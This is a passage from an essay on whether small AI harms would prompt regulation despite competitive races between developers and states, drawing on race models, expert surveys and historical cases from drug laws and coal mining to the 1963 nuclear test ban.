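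Armstrong and colleagues did not include a regulator, but a minimum safety level is an easy way to add one. The table keeps enmity at 0.5 and assumes both teams understand the risk. The last two columns show each team's expected payoff.

| Rule | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| At least 0.5, for A only | B | 0.3 | 70% | 0.15 | 0.3 |
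| Complete safety, for A only | B | 0.8 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Complete safety, for both | A | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |

A mild rule on A alone is the worst outcome in the table for both A and the world. It lets a less careful rival win, which is what opponents of regulation fear. A very strict rule on A alone also makes A lose the race, but it greatly reduces the danger because B no longer has to take many risks to win. A's payoff would be 0.4, the same as without any rule. But a government that hates its rival would do worse under the strict rule, with A's payoff falling from 0.2 to 0 at an enmity of 1.

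Both teams prefer a strict rule that binds them both to no rule, even though B is certain to lose under it. But B would like it even better if only A restrained itself, so each side has a reason to let the other go first. This supports the incentives hypothesis for states that act separately, and the scrutiny hypothesis for companies under one government, since that government can impose the arrangement in the last row of the table by law. Answering whether rival states have ever managed something similar would require looking at the history of arms control.

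### What rivals know about each other

After an accident, a government may demand that developers report what their systems can do, which could be harmful in the race model. With the numbers above (two teams, capabilities between 0 and 1, enmity of 0.5), the average chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It is about 56% if each knows only its own and 42% if both know both. At the highest enmity, the three figures are 50%, 67% and 67%. The model's risk is lowest when teams know neither capability because they can't tell whether a shortcut would win the race. But developers know a good deal about their own systems, so the practical question is whether they should also know about their rivals'.

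Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the effect of learning about a rival depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the original model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, which also affects real research. In their model, teams that discover they are far apart compete less, while teams that discover they are close may cut their precautions to get ahead.

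*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft of the same work, gives an example with high enmity. In that example, knowing a rival's capability raises the risk only if a team with a 0.2 lead in the final score has more than roughly a 77% chance of winning. In more uncertain races, openness makes both sides safer. The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's system is dangerous too, both sides take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

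Decisiveness could be high or low for AI. If progress comes mainly from using more computing power in known ways, the team with the most chips can expect to win, and even a small lead matters a lot. If progress depends on new ideas, the outcome is less predictable, and the compulsory incident reports that many voters support would be less likely to intensify the race. Rivals could also learn about the danger from reports that describe an accident and its causes without revealing how capable the system is.

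Rivalry doesn't always lead to recklessness in such models. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related analysis of when states use a technology before learning to make it safe, finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind holds off on using the technology until it catches up with the leader. In both models, the degree of hostility matters more than the existence of a rival.

### How dangerous experts think competition is

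Models like these show what could happen, but people still have to judge how likely it is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study conducted in late 2025 with 272 experts. In a Delphi study, participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. This one had three rounds and covered 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", which it described as developers or states rushing AI into use for strategic or economic advantage and so releasing unsafe systems.

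The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as before, and about a 7% chance if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Five other risks stayed above 10% even with such efforts, including dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. The experts seem to have thought competitive dynamics were comparatively easy to reduce.

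That moderately supports the scrutiny hypothesis, but only on whether rules would work. The experts had to assume that governments and companies would make the effort, which is doubtful if the incentives hypothesis is right. The study didn't specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones. Saeri and colleagues also warn that risk ratings that start high have more room to fall.

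The 16.6% figure estimates catastrophic rather than existential risk, and a loss of more than $100 billion or more than a million deaths counted as catastrophic. Experts rated only the risks in their own field, so the figure comes from part of the panel, and people who study racing may be unusually worried about it. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for AI catastrophes by 2030, though with much stricter definitions of catastrophe.

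The study's experts also judged users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave most of the responsibility for preventing harm to developers and governments. Saeri and colleagues conclude, much as Riley did in the 2023 study, that companies will not hold back enough on their own. Olson would have recognized this problem, in which companies have too little reason to be careful and the people at risk have too little reason to organize.

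### Does regulation cost a state its lead?

The geopolitical argument depends on the belief that safety rules slow a country down and that the lost time matters. Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules delay development enough to lose that lead, and being first adds more to a country's security than hasty development takes away.

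America's lead over China in AI has shrunk quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from different models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. This happened even though the United States had roughly ten times as much computing power for AI as China and attracted almost 12 times as much private investment. Abiri attributes this to know-how spreading quickly through published models, researchers who change jobs and falling costs. If a rival will catch up within months anyway, a country gains little by giving up its safety rules to stay ahead.

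These figures end in early 2025, and gaps can open again. Public rankings also leave out systems that companies have not released. More seriously, if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could be enough for the leader to pull away. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice could be rational if one year of superiority brought decisive advantages.

Quick diffusion poses another problem for the reply. If rivals are always close behind, teams are always in the kind of close race where they take the fewest precautions, according to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Although quick diffusion weakens the case for racing as a policy, it makes racing more tempting for a government that still believes in it.

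The evidence that regulation places little burden on companies is less direct, since much of it concerns the environment. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage innovation in cleaner technology. Clear rules may help AI companies too, by reducing uncertainty about their liability. However, the scrutiny hypothesis depends on rules strict enough to prevent much larger harms. A duty to publish test results might cost a developer almost nothing, but a rule that keeps it from training its next model for six months would plainly delay its work. Findings about moderate environmental standards are weak evidence about the effects of such a delay.

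Abiri's third point is that deregulation harms the country that chooses it. Careless developers leave their own society more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation, and adversaries soon gain the same dangerous capabilities, possibly including help with biological weapons. In the long run, a country may deploy systems it cannot control. This is a strong reply because it appeals to national self-interest and does not require trust in a rival. The race model supports it in one respect, since a disaster gives every team 0, including the winner.

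None of this by itself refutes the incentives hypothesis, which requires only that governments believe regulation would make them lose the lead. Much of Abiri's own evidence shows how widely American politicians hold that belief, and they have kept it even as the American lead has shrunk. But the reply does show that the belief is open to challenge, and a small-scale harm could challenge it better than an academic article can. If an American AI system damaged American hospitals, it would be hard to argue that weak rules keep the country secure. An attack with a Chinese system, however, would probably strengthen the belief.

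### Companies that ask for rules

Another reply is that the largest companies sometimes want regulation. Judging by the models above, their reasons may be honest. In the race model, both competitors are better off under a strict rule that binds them, and a company that wants to be careful may need the law to make its competitors careful too. Laufer and colleagues suggest a similar reason why companies openly call for regulation.

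Stigler gives a more self-interested reason for companies to support regulation. An expensive licensing system harms a start-up more than it does a company with hundreds of lawyers. A single national law can also protect developers from stricter state laws. In March 2025 submissions to the US government, OpenAI proposed a voluntary federal partnership and Google asked for protection from state laws on frontier models. Both requests would have replaced possible duties with lighter ones or none.

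A company's support for "regulation" in general is therefore weak evidence for the scrutiny hypothesis. Support for a particular rule that would delay its own products is much better evidence, especially if the company keeps supporting the rule once it has a realistic chance of passing. Recent delays and rollbacks of AI laws offer some chances to look for such support.

Political spending also shows that the industry is not united. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards, though this is less than a sixth of what Leading the Future raised in 2025. Olson's small groups are powerful because their members want the same thing. When members disagree, a legislator who wants strict rules after an accident can find money and technical advice inside the industry, and opponents find it harder to claim that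 every serious AI company considers the rules unworkable.

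## How consumer and industrial technologies came to be regulated

Lawmakers have often had to weigh public alarm against commercial resistance since 1900, and their choices have varied widely. A medicine that killed about a hundred Americans led to a strict drug law within nine months. Cars killed tens of thousands of Americans a year for decades before Congress set safety standards for them. Genetic engineering was restricted before it had any known victims.

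### Laws that followed limited harm

In June 1937 a salesman for S.E. Massengill, a drug company in Tennessee, reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors had used safely in tablets and powder against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. No law required a safety test, and the company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

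Massengill began shipping "Elixir Sulfanilamide" in early September. On October 11 doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison in the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to track down the elixir, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The rest killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

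The FDA could seize the drug only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it didn't, so the agency charged the company with misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no legal authority to recover it.

A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had by then been stalled in Congress for five years, according to FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*. The public outcry led Congress to pass it, and Franklin Roosevelt signed it on June 25, 1938. Because of the disaster, the bill also gained a section requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* describes how this moved the FDA from mainly confiscating adulterated drugs towards evaluating new ones.

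Other drugs had done serious harm without the same result. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, reminded the public that dinitrophenol, a slimming drug, had been killing and blinding people for years. The elixir killed within weeks, and its victims had all taken one product from one company. It also appeared after most of the arguments over the bill were settled. Without the disaster, the bill might well have passed a year or two later, though probably with weaker rules on new drugs.

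In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 law, Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin note that scholars now commonly say regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. This "tragedy narrative" is the main rival to the theory that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit. Its triggers include a journalist's exposé, a gas leak that kills thousands in a night and an epidemic of birth defects that emerges over years. Because so many kinds of event count as triggers, a historian can find one before almost any law, so finding one is weak evidence that it caused the law.

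Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused thousands of children in Europe, Canada and elsewhere to be born with missing or shortened limbs. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve the drug for sale in the United States because there was too little evidence that it was safe. Even so, its American distributor had sent it to more than 1,200 doctors for what the company called clinical trials.

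FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* reports 17 American births with deformities tied to thalidomide. Jennifer Vanderbes, who interviewed survivors for a book, disputes this figure and estimates in Scientific American's *Wonder Drug Explores Thalidomide's Secret History and Harms in the U.S.* that the drug injured a couple of hundred people in the country. Nobody can establish the exact number because doctors passed pills to colleagues without keeping records. In 1962, Congress acted on the cases it knew about, which were few in the United States and very numerous abroad.

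Here too, a bill was already in Congress. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings since 1959 on high drug prices and misleading advertising, and his bill was losing momentum when he alerted the press to thalidomide in July 1962. Congress passed a revised version unanimously on October 2. Under the old law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA failed to object within 60 days. The new law required the FDA to approve each drug before sale and manufacturers to prove with controlled studies that it worked.

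The law only loosely matched the harm that prompted it. Thalidomide was dangerous, and Kelsey had kept it off the market with the FDA's existing power to demand proof of safety, so a requirement to prove effectiveness would not have been the obvious response. The tragedy gave reformers a strong law, but much of what Kefauver had wanted to do about prices dropped out of the bill, and the drug companies protected what mattered most to their profits.

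The air collision that did most to create the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) also followed years of warnings. On June 30, 1956, TWA and United airliners left Los Angeles three minutes apart. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* recounts that the TWA crew asked to climb to 21,000 feet, and that controllers refused because United would be crossing at that altitude. The controllers then let TWA fly 1,000 feet above the clouds, which brought it to 21,000 feet anyway and left the pilots responsible for seeing each other.

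About 18 minutes before two aircraft collided over the Grand Canyon, a controller in Salt Lake City had reports from both, giving the same altitude and the same estimated time at the next checkpoint. The rules did not require the controller to warn the pilots in that airspace, and the controller did not. All 128 people on board the two aircraft died.

The United States had recorded 80 mid-air collisions between 1950 and 1955, though none between two large airliners. The civilian agency in charge of air traffic was weak and had suffered budget cuts. It also disagreed with the military about which navigation system to adopt, but the two sides compromised within two months of the disaster. Congress held hearings, the agency's budget grew, and in August 1957 Dwight Eisenhower signed a law to modernize air traffic control.

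The independent agency took longer to create. Eisenhower had asked an adviser, Edward Curtis, to plan reforms four months before the collision, and Curtis recommended the new agency in May 1957. According to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, two more collisions between military and civilian aircraft followed in the spring of 1958. Eisenhower did not ask Congress to create the agency until that June, and he signed the law in August. *Air Law*, a law-review comment on the act, credits several air tragedies with prompting Congress to act.

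The incentives hypothesis easily explains this case. Airlines had been delaying purchases of navigation equipment until the government chose a standard, and passengers' fear of flying was bad for business. Regulation burdened the industry but also provided a service it needed. The danger persisted for a time after the new agency was created, and in December 1960 two airliners collided over New York, killing 134 people.

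### Three Mile Island and the reactors nobody ordered

In March 1979 a cooling failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania melted part of a reactor's core. Little radiation escaped, and researchers have not established that anyone died from it. The accident can look like the clearest example of the scrutiny hypothesis, because it did little harm and appeared to stop an industry.

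The Three Mile Island accident led to stricter rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had power over reactors, so it could act without a new law. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes how federal officials tightened inspections, set new training standards for operators and overhauled licensing between 1979 and 1985.

But American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the accident. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reported that orders fell from a peak of 41 in 1973 to two in 1978. Safety and environmental concerns had stretched the average time to build a plant from about seven years in 1970 to twelve. Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE* adds that in the early 1970s the industry faced low demand forecasts, financing trouble and competition from coal.

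Utilities continued to cancel nuclear plants after 1979. Five soon dropped plans for nine plants, and Time's *Four years after the big scare, nuclear power remains troubled* reported that work stopped on 18 reactors in 1982 alone. According to Power Magazine, by 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 units, nearly 45% of the capacity they had ever ordered. It is impossible to say how many of these would have survived without the accident, because new rules raised costs when the plants were already poor investments.

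The nuclear industry was already losing customers when regulation came, and utilities could burn coal instead. France, which had little fuel of its own, kept building reactors. The effects of an accident in an industry that is losing money are a poor guide to what would happen in AI, which attracts heavy investment.

### Harm that governments tolerated for decades

In New York in 1899, Henry Bliss became the first recorded American pedestrian killed by a car. By 1965, traffic accidents were killing about 47,000 Americans a year. States licensed drivers and set speed limits, but the federal government let manufacturers decide how safe an ordinary car should be.

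Carmakers could plausibly say in their defense that most crashes involve a driver's mistake. Reformers answered that a mistake need not be fatal. Much of the injury in a crash comes from a "second collision", when the people inside hit the steering column, the dashboard or the windshield, all of which a manufacturer can redesign. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, brought this argument to a wide audience in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965).

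General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader's life. In March 1966 its president apologized to him before a Senate subcommittee, and that September Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for all new cars. This became possible because people changed whom they blamed for car deaths they already knew about, not because of any single crash. The scandal also made it embarrassing for legislators to side with General Motors, then the country's largest industrial company. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* lists Nader's work only as having "purportedly" led to the law.

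The 1966 law has lasted, but customers as well as companies can weaken the safety rules made under it. Regulators allowed manufacturers to meet one standard with a device that stopped a car from starting until those in front buckled their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress forbade the agency to require it.

Early in its history, leaded gasoline caused the kind of sudden, visible harm that might have led to strict rules. In October 1924 five workers died, several after violent hallucinations, at a New Jersey refinery that was making tetraethyl lead, an additive that helps engines run smoothly. Newspapers called leaded gasoline "loony gas". New York City and several other places banned its sale, and the manufacturer suspended sales nationally while the US Surgeon General investigated.

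The investigators had only a few months. They examined garage workers and drivers, found no clear cases of poisoning and reported in 1926 that they saw no good grounds for a ban. They also warned that harm might appear after longer exposure and asked for more research. Sales resumed, the government did not fund the research, and for about four decades scientists paid by the industry dominated the field.

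The refinery deaths led people to treat lead as a danger to workers who handled it in concentrated form. Factories became more careful, while exhaust from millions of cars spread small amounts of lead through the air everyone breathed. The United States first ordered general reductions in the lead in gasoline in 1973 and banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles from 1996, 72 years after the deaths. One reason for the change, unrelated to poisoning, was that new cars needed catalytic converters to meet smog rules, and lead ruined them.

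This is the most worrying precedent for whether rules fit the harms that prompt them. People noticed the accident, correctly identified its cause and responded quickly, but they addressed only the form of the danger that had frightened them, while a far larger danger from the same substance continued.

Cigarettes did more damage than any other product discussed here. Careful studies linked them to lung cancer in 1950. The US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964, and from 1966 a federal law required a mild warning on packets. That law also stopped states and cities from requiring stronger warnings, which suited the tobacco companies. Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971 but did not give the FDA power over tobacco products until 2009.

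A smoker who dies of lung cancer may have started 40 years earlier, and many lifelong smokers never get it. Tobacco companies used this uncertainty by funding research into other possible causes and telling the public that whether smoking caused cancer was still an open question. Tobacco also supported farmers and supplied tax revenue, and many legislators represented states that grew it. Large numbers of deaths did little to overcome these obstacles to regulation, because each death looked like the result of an ordinary illness.

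Social media resembles tobacco in some respects, but researchers still disagree about how much harm it does. Teenagers' mental health has worsened in several countries since about 2012, but other things also changed over that period, and the platforms hold much of the data that could settle the question. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research in which some teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies.

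Individual deaths have influenced regulation more than statistics have. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London, killed herself in 2017 after viewing large amounts of online material about self-harm and suicide. Her father campaigned for years, and in 2022 a coroner found that the material had contributed to her death. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, and the duties to protect children from such material took effect in July 2025.

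In December 2025, Australia went further and barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms. By mid-January 2026, companies had shut about 4.7 million accounts there, though that figure does not measure how many children regained access. In the United States, the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Early in 2026, a Los Angeles jury began hearing one of thousands of lawsuits accusing the platforms of addicting children.

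The countries that acted first are not home to the largest platforms, which are American. Australia could impose strict rules without harming a leading national industry, whereas members of Congress had to deal with companies that employ their voters and fund their campaigns. American free-speech law is another obstacle, so the contrast doesn't prove that commercial interest explains the delay. Still, it suggests that a strict law in one country is weak evidence of what the frontier AI developers' home country will do.

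### Rules that came before any demonstrated harm

The scrutiny hypothesis assumes that somebody must be hurt first, but biology has two exceptions. In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments.

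About 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of American biology, turned this approach into rules. Researchers had to use physical barriers and, for many experiments, weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

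These rules bound only institutions that took the agency's money. Congress considered several bills to cover private companies too, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. As experiments continued without accidents, the agency relaxed its requirements, starting in the late 1970s. That was reasonable if the original fears were exaggerated, as most biologists came to believe. But the researchers who proposed the pause had little money at stake, and their field had hardly any commercial products yet. A similar pause would cost AI companies with large revenues much more.

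European restrictions on genetically modified crops faced stronger opposition. The European Community required approval for such crops from 1990, before farmers there grew them commercially. Public hostility rose sharply in the late 1990s, and European governments approved no new crops from 1998 to 2004. Strict labeling and tracing rules followed. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that Europe had unduly delayed approvals. Most European countries still grow almost no genetically modified crops.

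Nobody had shown that an approved genetically modified crop had made people ill. But in March 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to humans. The first shipments of modified soybeans reached Europe later that year, and consumers who had lost trust in officials over beef were unwilling to trust them about the soybeans.

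Europe gave up less by restricting genetically modified crops than the disputes over them might suggest. Its farmers already produced plenty of food, the companies with the most to gain were largely American, and supermarkets could win customers by removing modified ingredients. In late 2025, European negotiators agreed to loosen the rules for some gene-edited plants, partly out of concern about competitiveness. Precautionary rules can evidently last for decades despite foreign pressure, but they are more likely to be loosened when domestic industry wants the technology.

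### Which conditions made a difference

The table compares the ten cases. Times run from the first widely reported harm unless it gives another starting point.

| Case | Harm before the rules | Time until binding rules | What the rules did | Main resistance | Proposal waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Over 100 deaths | Under 9 months | Required proof of safety before sale | Drug makers | Yes, for 5 years |
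| Thalidomide in the US | 17 births by the official count, perhaps hundreds of injuries | About 3 months from Kefauver's alert to the press | Required proof of effectiveness and FDA approval | Drug makers | Yes, mainly on prices and marketing |
| Grand Canyon collision | 128 deaths | 2 years | Created one agency for civil and military airspace | Military and civilian rivalry, tight budgets | Reform plan under way |
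| Three Mile Island | No established deaths | Months | Tightened inspection and training | Utilities, over cost | No, but a regulator had the power |
| Cars in the US | Over a million deaths | 67 years | Set safety standards for new cars | Carmakers | Hearings had begun |
| Leaded gasoline in the US | Refinery deaths, then slow mass exposure | 49 years to general limits, 72 to a ban | Removed lead from fuel | Oil, chemical and car companies | No |
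| Tobacco in the US | Millions of deaths | About 15 years to a label, 59 to FDA control | Warnings, advertising limits, product rules | Tobacco companies | Yes, repeatedly |
| Social media | Disputed | 17 years (Britain) and 19 (Australia) after Facebook opened to the public | Child-safety duties, minimum age | Platforms, free-speech groups | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | None shown | 2 years after scientists' public warning | Set precautions for funded laboratories | Some scientists | Scientists wrote one |
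| Modified crops in Europe | None shown | Before commercial growing | Required approval, later labels | Seed companies, exporting countries | Not needed |

The size of the harm explains very little about how heavily a technology was regulated. If anything, the products that killed the most people were regulated less heavily, because they were already common and profitable by the time the evidence of harm was strong. A product whose danger is apparent when it is new has fewer people to defend it.

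Suddenness helped bring about regulation after the 1937 and 1956 disasters. The refinery deaths of 1924 were also sudden, but they had no comparable effect because the wider danger was gradual and nobody could yet demonstrate it. A clear cause seems to matter more than suddenness. Chemists found the poison in the elixir within days, and thalidomide caused injuries so unusual that doctors could connect them to a single drug. Lung cancer and a teenager's depression have many possible causes, so companies can dispute whether their products are responsible.

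People can agree on what caused a harm and still dispute who is responsible. The public knew that cars killed people, but manufacturers successfully blamed drivers for half a century. Companies whose AI systems cause harm can similarly blame careless users, at least until someone shows that a different design would have prevented the harm.

Both drug cases and the British campaign over social media involved victims whom people could identify and pity, especially children. But children breathed leaded exhaust for decades without anybody knowing which of them it had harmed. Identifying victims depends largely on knowing what caused the harm, so having identifiable victims and having a known cause are hardly separate conditions.

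The effect of industry size is harder to judge. Massengill was a small company, and thalidomide was not yet on sale in America, so neither drug law took a popular product off the shelves. But General Motors was enormous and still failed to stop the 1966 car law. In all the slow cases, effective rules threatened products that large companies already depended on. The 1966 law raised the cost of cars without reducing demand for them, which may be why the industry eventually accepted it. Rules that make an AI system safer to sell should therefore be much easier to pass than rules that stop a company from training one.

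Having a proposal ready seems close to necessary for passing a statute quickly, but far from sufficient. In nearly every case where regulation came quickly, a proposal was already waiting. The exception is Three Mile Island, where an agency could act under powers it already had. In 1924, alarm about lead produced no statute because no proposal was ready. But tobacco proposals failed for years, and a child-safety bill never became law even though most senators voted for it.

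These ten cases cannot show how much each condition contributes, because the conditions tend to occur together and the cases were chosen partly because of how they turned out. Much of the evidence also comes from histories that the FDA and FAA published about themselves, and an agency has reason to present its founding as the natural response to a tragedy.

### Accidents that changed nothing

To estimate how often harm leads to regulation, researchers need to start with every accident in a field and see what happened next. A historian who examined 20 laws and found a disaster before each one could not conclude that disasters usually lead to laws, because there may have been 1,000 other disasters that led to none, and few people write about those. For example, a 1949 collision at Arlington, Virginia, that killed 55 people takes up one line in the FAA's own list of airliner collisions, while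 the Grand Canyon collision has a long account with photographs.

American coal mining comes close to allowing this. CDC's *Underground Coal Mining Disasters and Fatalities* counts 513 underground disasters from 1900 to 2006, each with at least five deaths, that killed 11,606 miners in total. The *Legislative History* from MSHA, the federal mine safety agency, lists seven laws between 1910 and 1966. The major acts of 1969, 1977 and 2006 bring the total to ten, or about one for every 51 disasters.

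This ratio is rough, because several disasters may have contributed to one law, states passed their own laws, and some disasters led to better enforcement without a new statute. The CDC states that many of the disasters led to legislation. But even if five disasters contributed to each federal law, about 90% of the disasters would have led to no federal law.

Some of the laws were also very weak. In 1907, explosions at four mines killed 692 people. Congress responded three years later by creating a Bureau of Mines that could do research but had no power to inspect mines. Federal inspectors gained the right to enter mines only in 1941. A 1952 law let them order miners out of immediate danger, but exempted mines with fewer than 15 employees. The strictest law came in 1969, after an explosion in West Virginia killed 78 miners.

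Congress later reacted to much smaller losses. In 2006, three accidents killed 19 miners in five months. That year, Congress required mines to store extra oxygen along escape routes and install wireless communication. Disasters had become rare by then, averaging one every four years from 1985 to 2005, compared with 20 in 1909 alone. An accident that would have seemed ordinary in 1909 was now shocking, and a federal agency was ready to write and enforce detailed rules. If AI follows this pattern, its earliest harms may get the weakest response.

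Regulation can come eventually even if each accident is unlikely to prompt it. If each disaster had an independent 2% chance of producing a law, the chance of at least one law would be about 18% after 10 disasters and 64% after 50. Miners eventually got strong protection because the industry kept having accidents and no single accident could destroy it or the country. If only a few small AI harms occur before a very large one, regulation would have to come faster than this for the scrutiny hypothesis to hold.

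*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) avoided the selection problem in a different field by comparing 85 countries, including those where little had happened. It measured how frequent and severe floods, storms and other natural hazards were in each country from 2007 to 2011, relative to that country's past, and how the country's policies for reducing disaster risk then changed from 2011 to 2015.

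Countries with more frequent or more severe hazards did not improve their policies more than other countries did. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, whether the researchers measured severity by deaths, people affected or economic losses. Individual countries still differed greatly. Chile and Japan had similarly severe hazards by their own standards, but Chile reported large improvements and Japan almost none.

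That is a serious reason not to assume that damage leads to reform, but it applies only loosely to AI. Governments rated their own policies on a five-point scale, and they may rate themselves more harshly just after a disaster. Floods also have no manufacturer to regulate. Because Nohrstedt and colleagues averaged over all hazards, they could have missed a strong effect from a few exceptional ones.

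Rosbach's *Natural disasters must be unusual or deadly to prompt local climate policy* describes an Oregon State University study of American communities that experienced extreme weather. In the study, policy change depended on a combination of deaths, sustained media coverage, how unusual the event was and the community's politics. A new kind of AI accident would be unusual at first, but probably not after it had happened ten times.

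Harm can also lead to stricter enforcement of existing rules. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Coal Mining*, found that government inspections and penalties increased after deaths at a mine, and that the rate of less severe accidents fell by 10%. Counting only new laws would miss this effect, which depends on having inspectors with legal powers in place before the accident.

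## How technologies that states competed over were restrained

Cars, medicines and coal mines made money, but no government feared losing a war because a rival had more of them. Testing the geopolitical half of the incentives hypothesis therefore means asking whether a small-scale harm has ever restrained a technology that rival states wanted. The closest cases are nuclear testing, chemical and biological weapons, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and the editing of human embryos. Governments restrained something in each of them, so these cases can't show how often harm leads to restraint, but they do show what states were willing to give up.

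### Fallout and the test ban

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons but got 15, and fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. It landed on more than 200 Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The crew fell sick, and one died that September. People in Japan panicked about radioactive tuna, and the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, lists such economic worries among the reasons world opinion turned against testing.

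The historian Toshihiro Higuchi told the magazine Distillations that Bravo made people realize contamination could reach them through their food, water and air. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on tests. The United States finished its planned series anyway. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports 67 American tests in the Pacific between 1946 and 1958.

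Protest against nuclear testing grew as scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and in children's teeth. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing under an informal moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and within two months had exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. John F. Kennedy said he deplored having to test in the atmosphere again, but argued that a nation that refrained from testing could not match the progress of one that continued. The United States resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962.

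The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on August 5, 1963, more than nine years after Bravo. It forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but permits them underground, partly because underground tests were harder to verify. Each side could detect an atmospheric test from outside the other's territory, but a small underground explosion could pass for an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Both also knew from experience that they could go on developing weapons underground.

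The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty on condition that the government kept up a vigorous program of underground tests and stayed ready to resume atmospheric ones. The two superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. France and China refused to sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

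The treaty therefore removed most of the fallout, which benefited public health, but the danger of nuclear war remained. The treaty may also have weakened the pressure to do more. In "From Activism to Apathy" (1984), the historian Paul Boyer described how American concern about nuclear weapons collapsed after 1963, partly because the treaty made the danger seem smaller. But the treaty also showed that the superpowers could reach an agreement and keep it. They signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, though it is hard to say how much these owed to the test ban.

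The people whom Bravo harmed most had little influence on how nuclear testing was restrained. Fallout became politically urgent when it turned up in milk that voters drank in the countries that tested. National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* describes severe health effects on Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles from the explosion. By the early 2000s the compensation tribunal lacked the money to pay its awards in full, and the US Supreme Court rejected a Marshallese petition in 2010, according to the Nuclear Museum.

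### What the missile crisis explains

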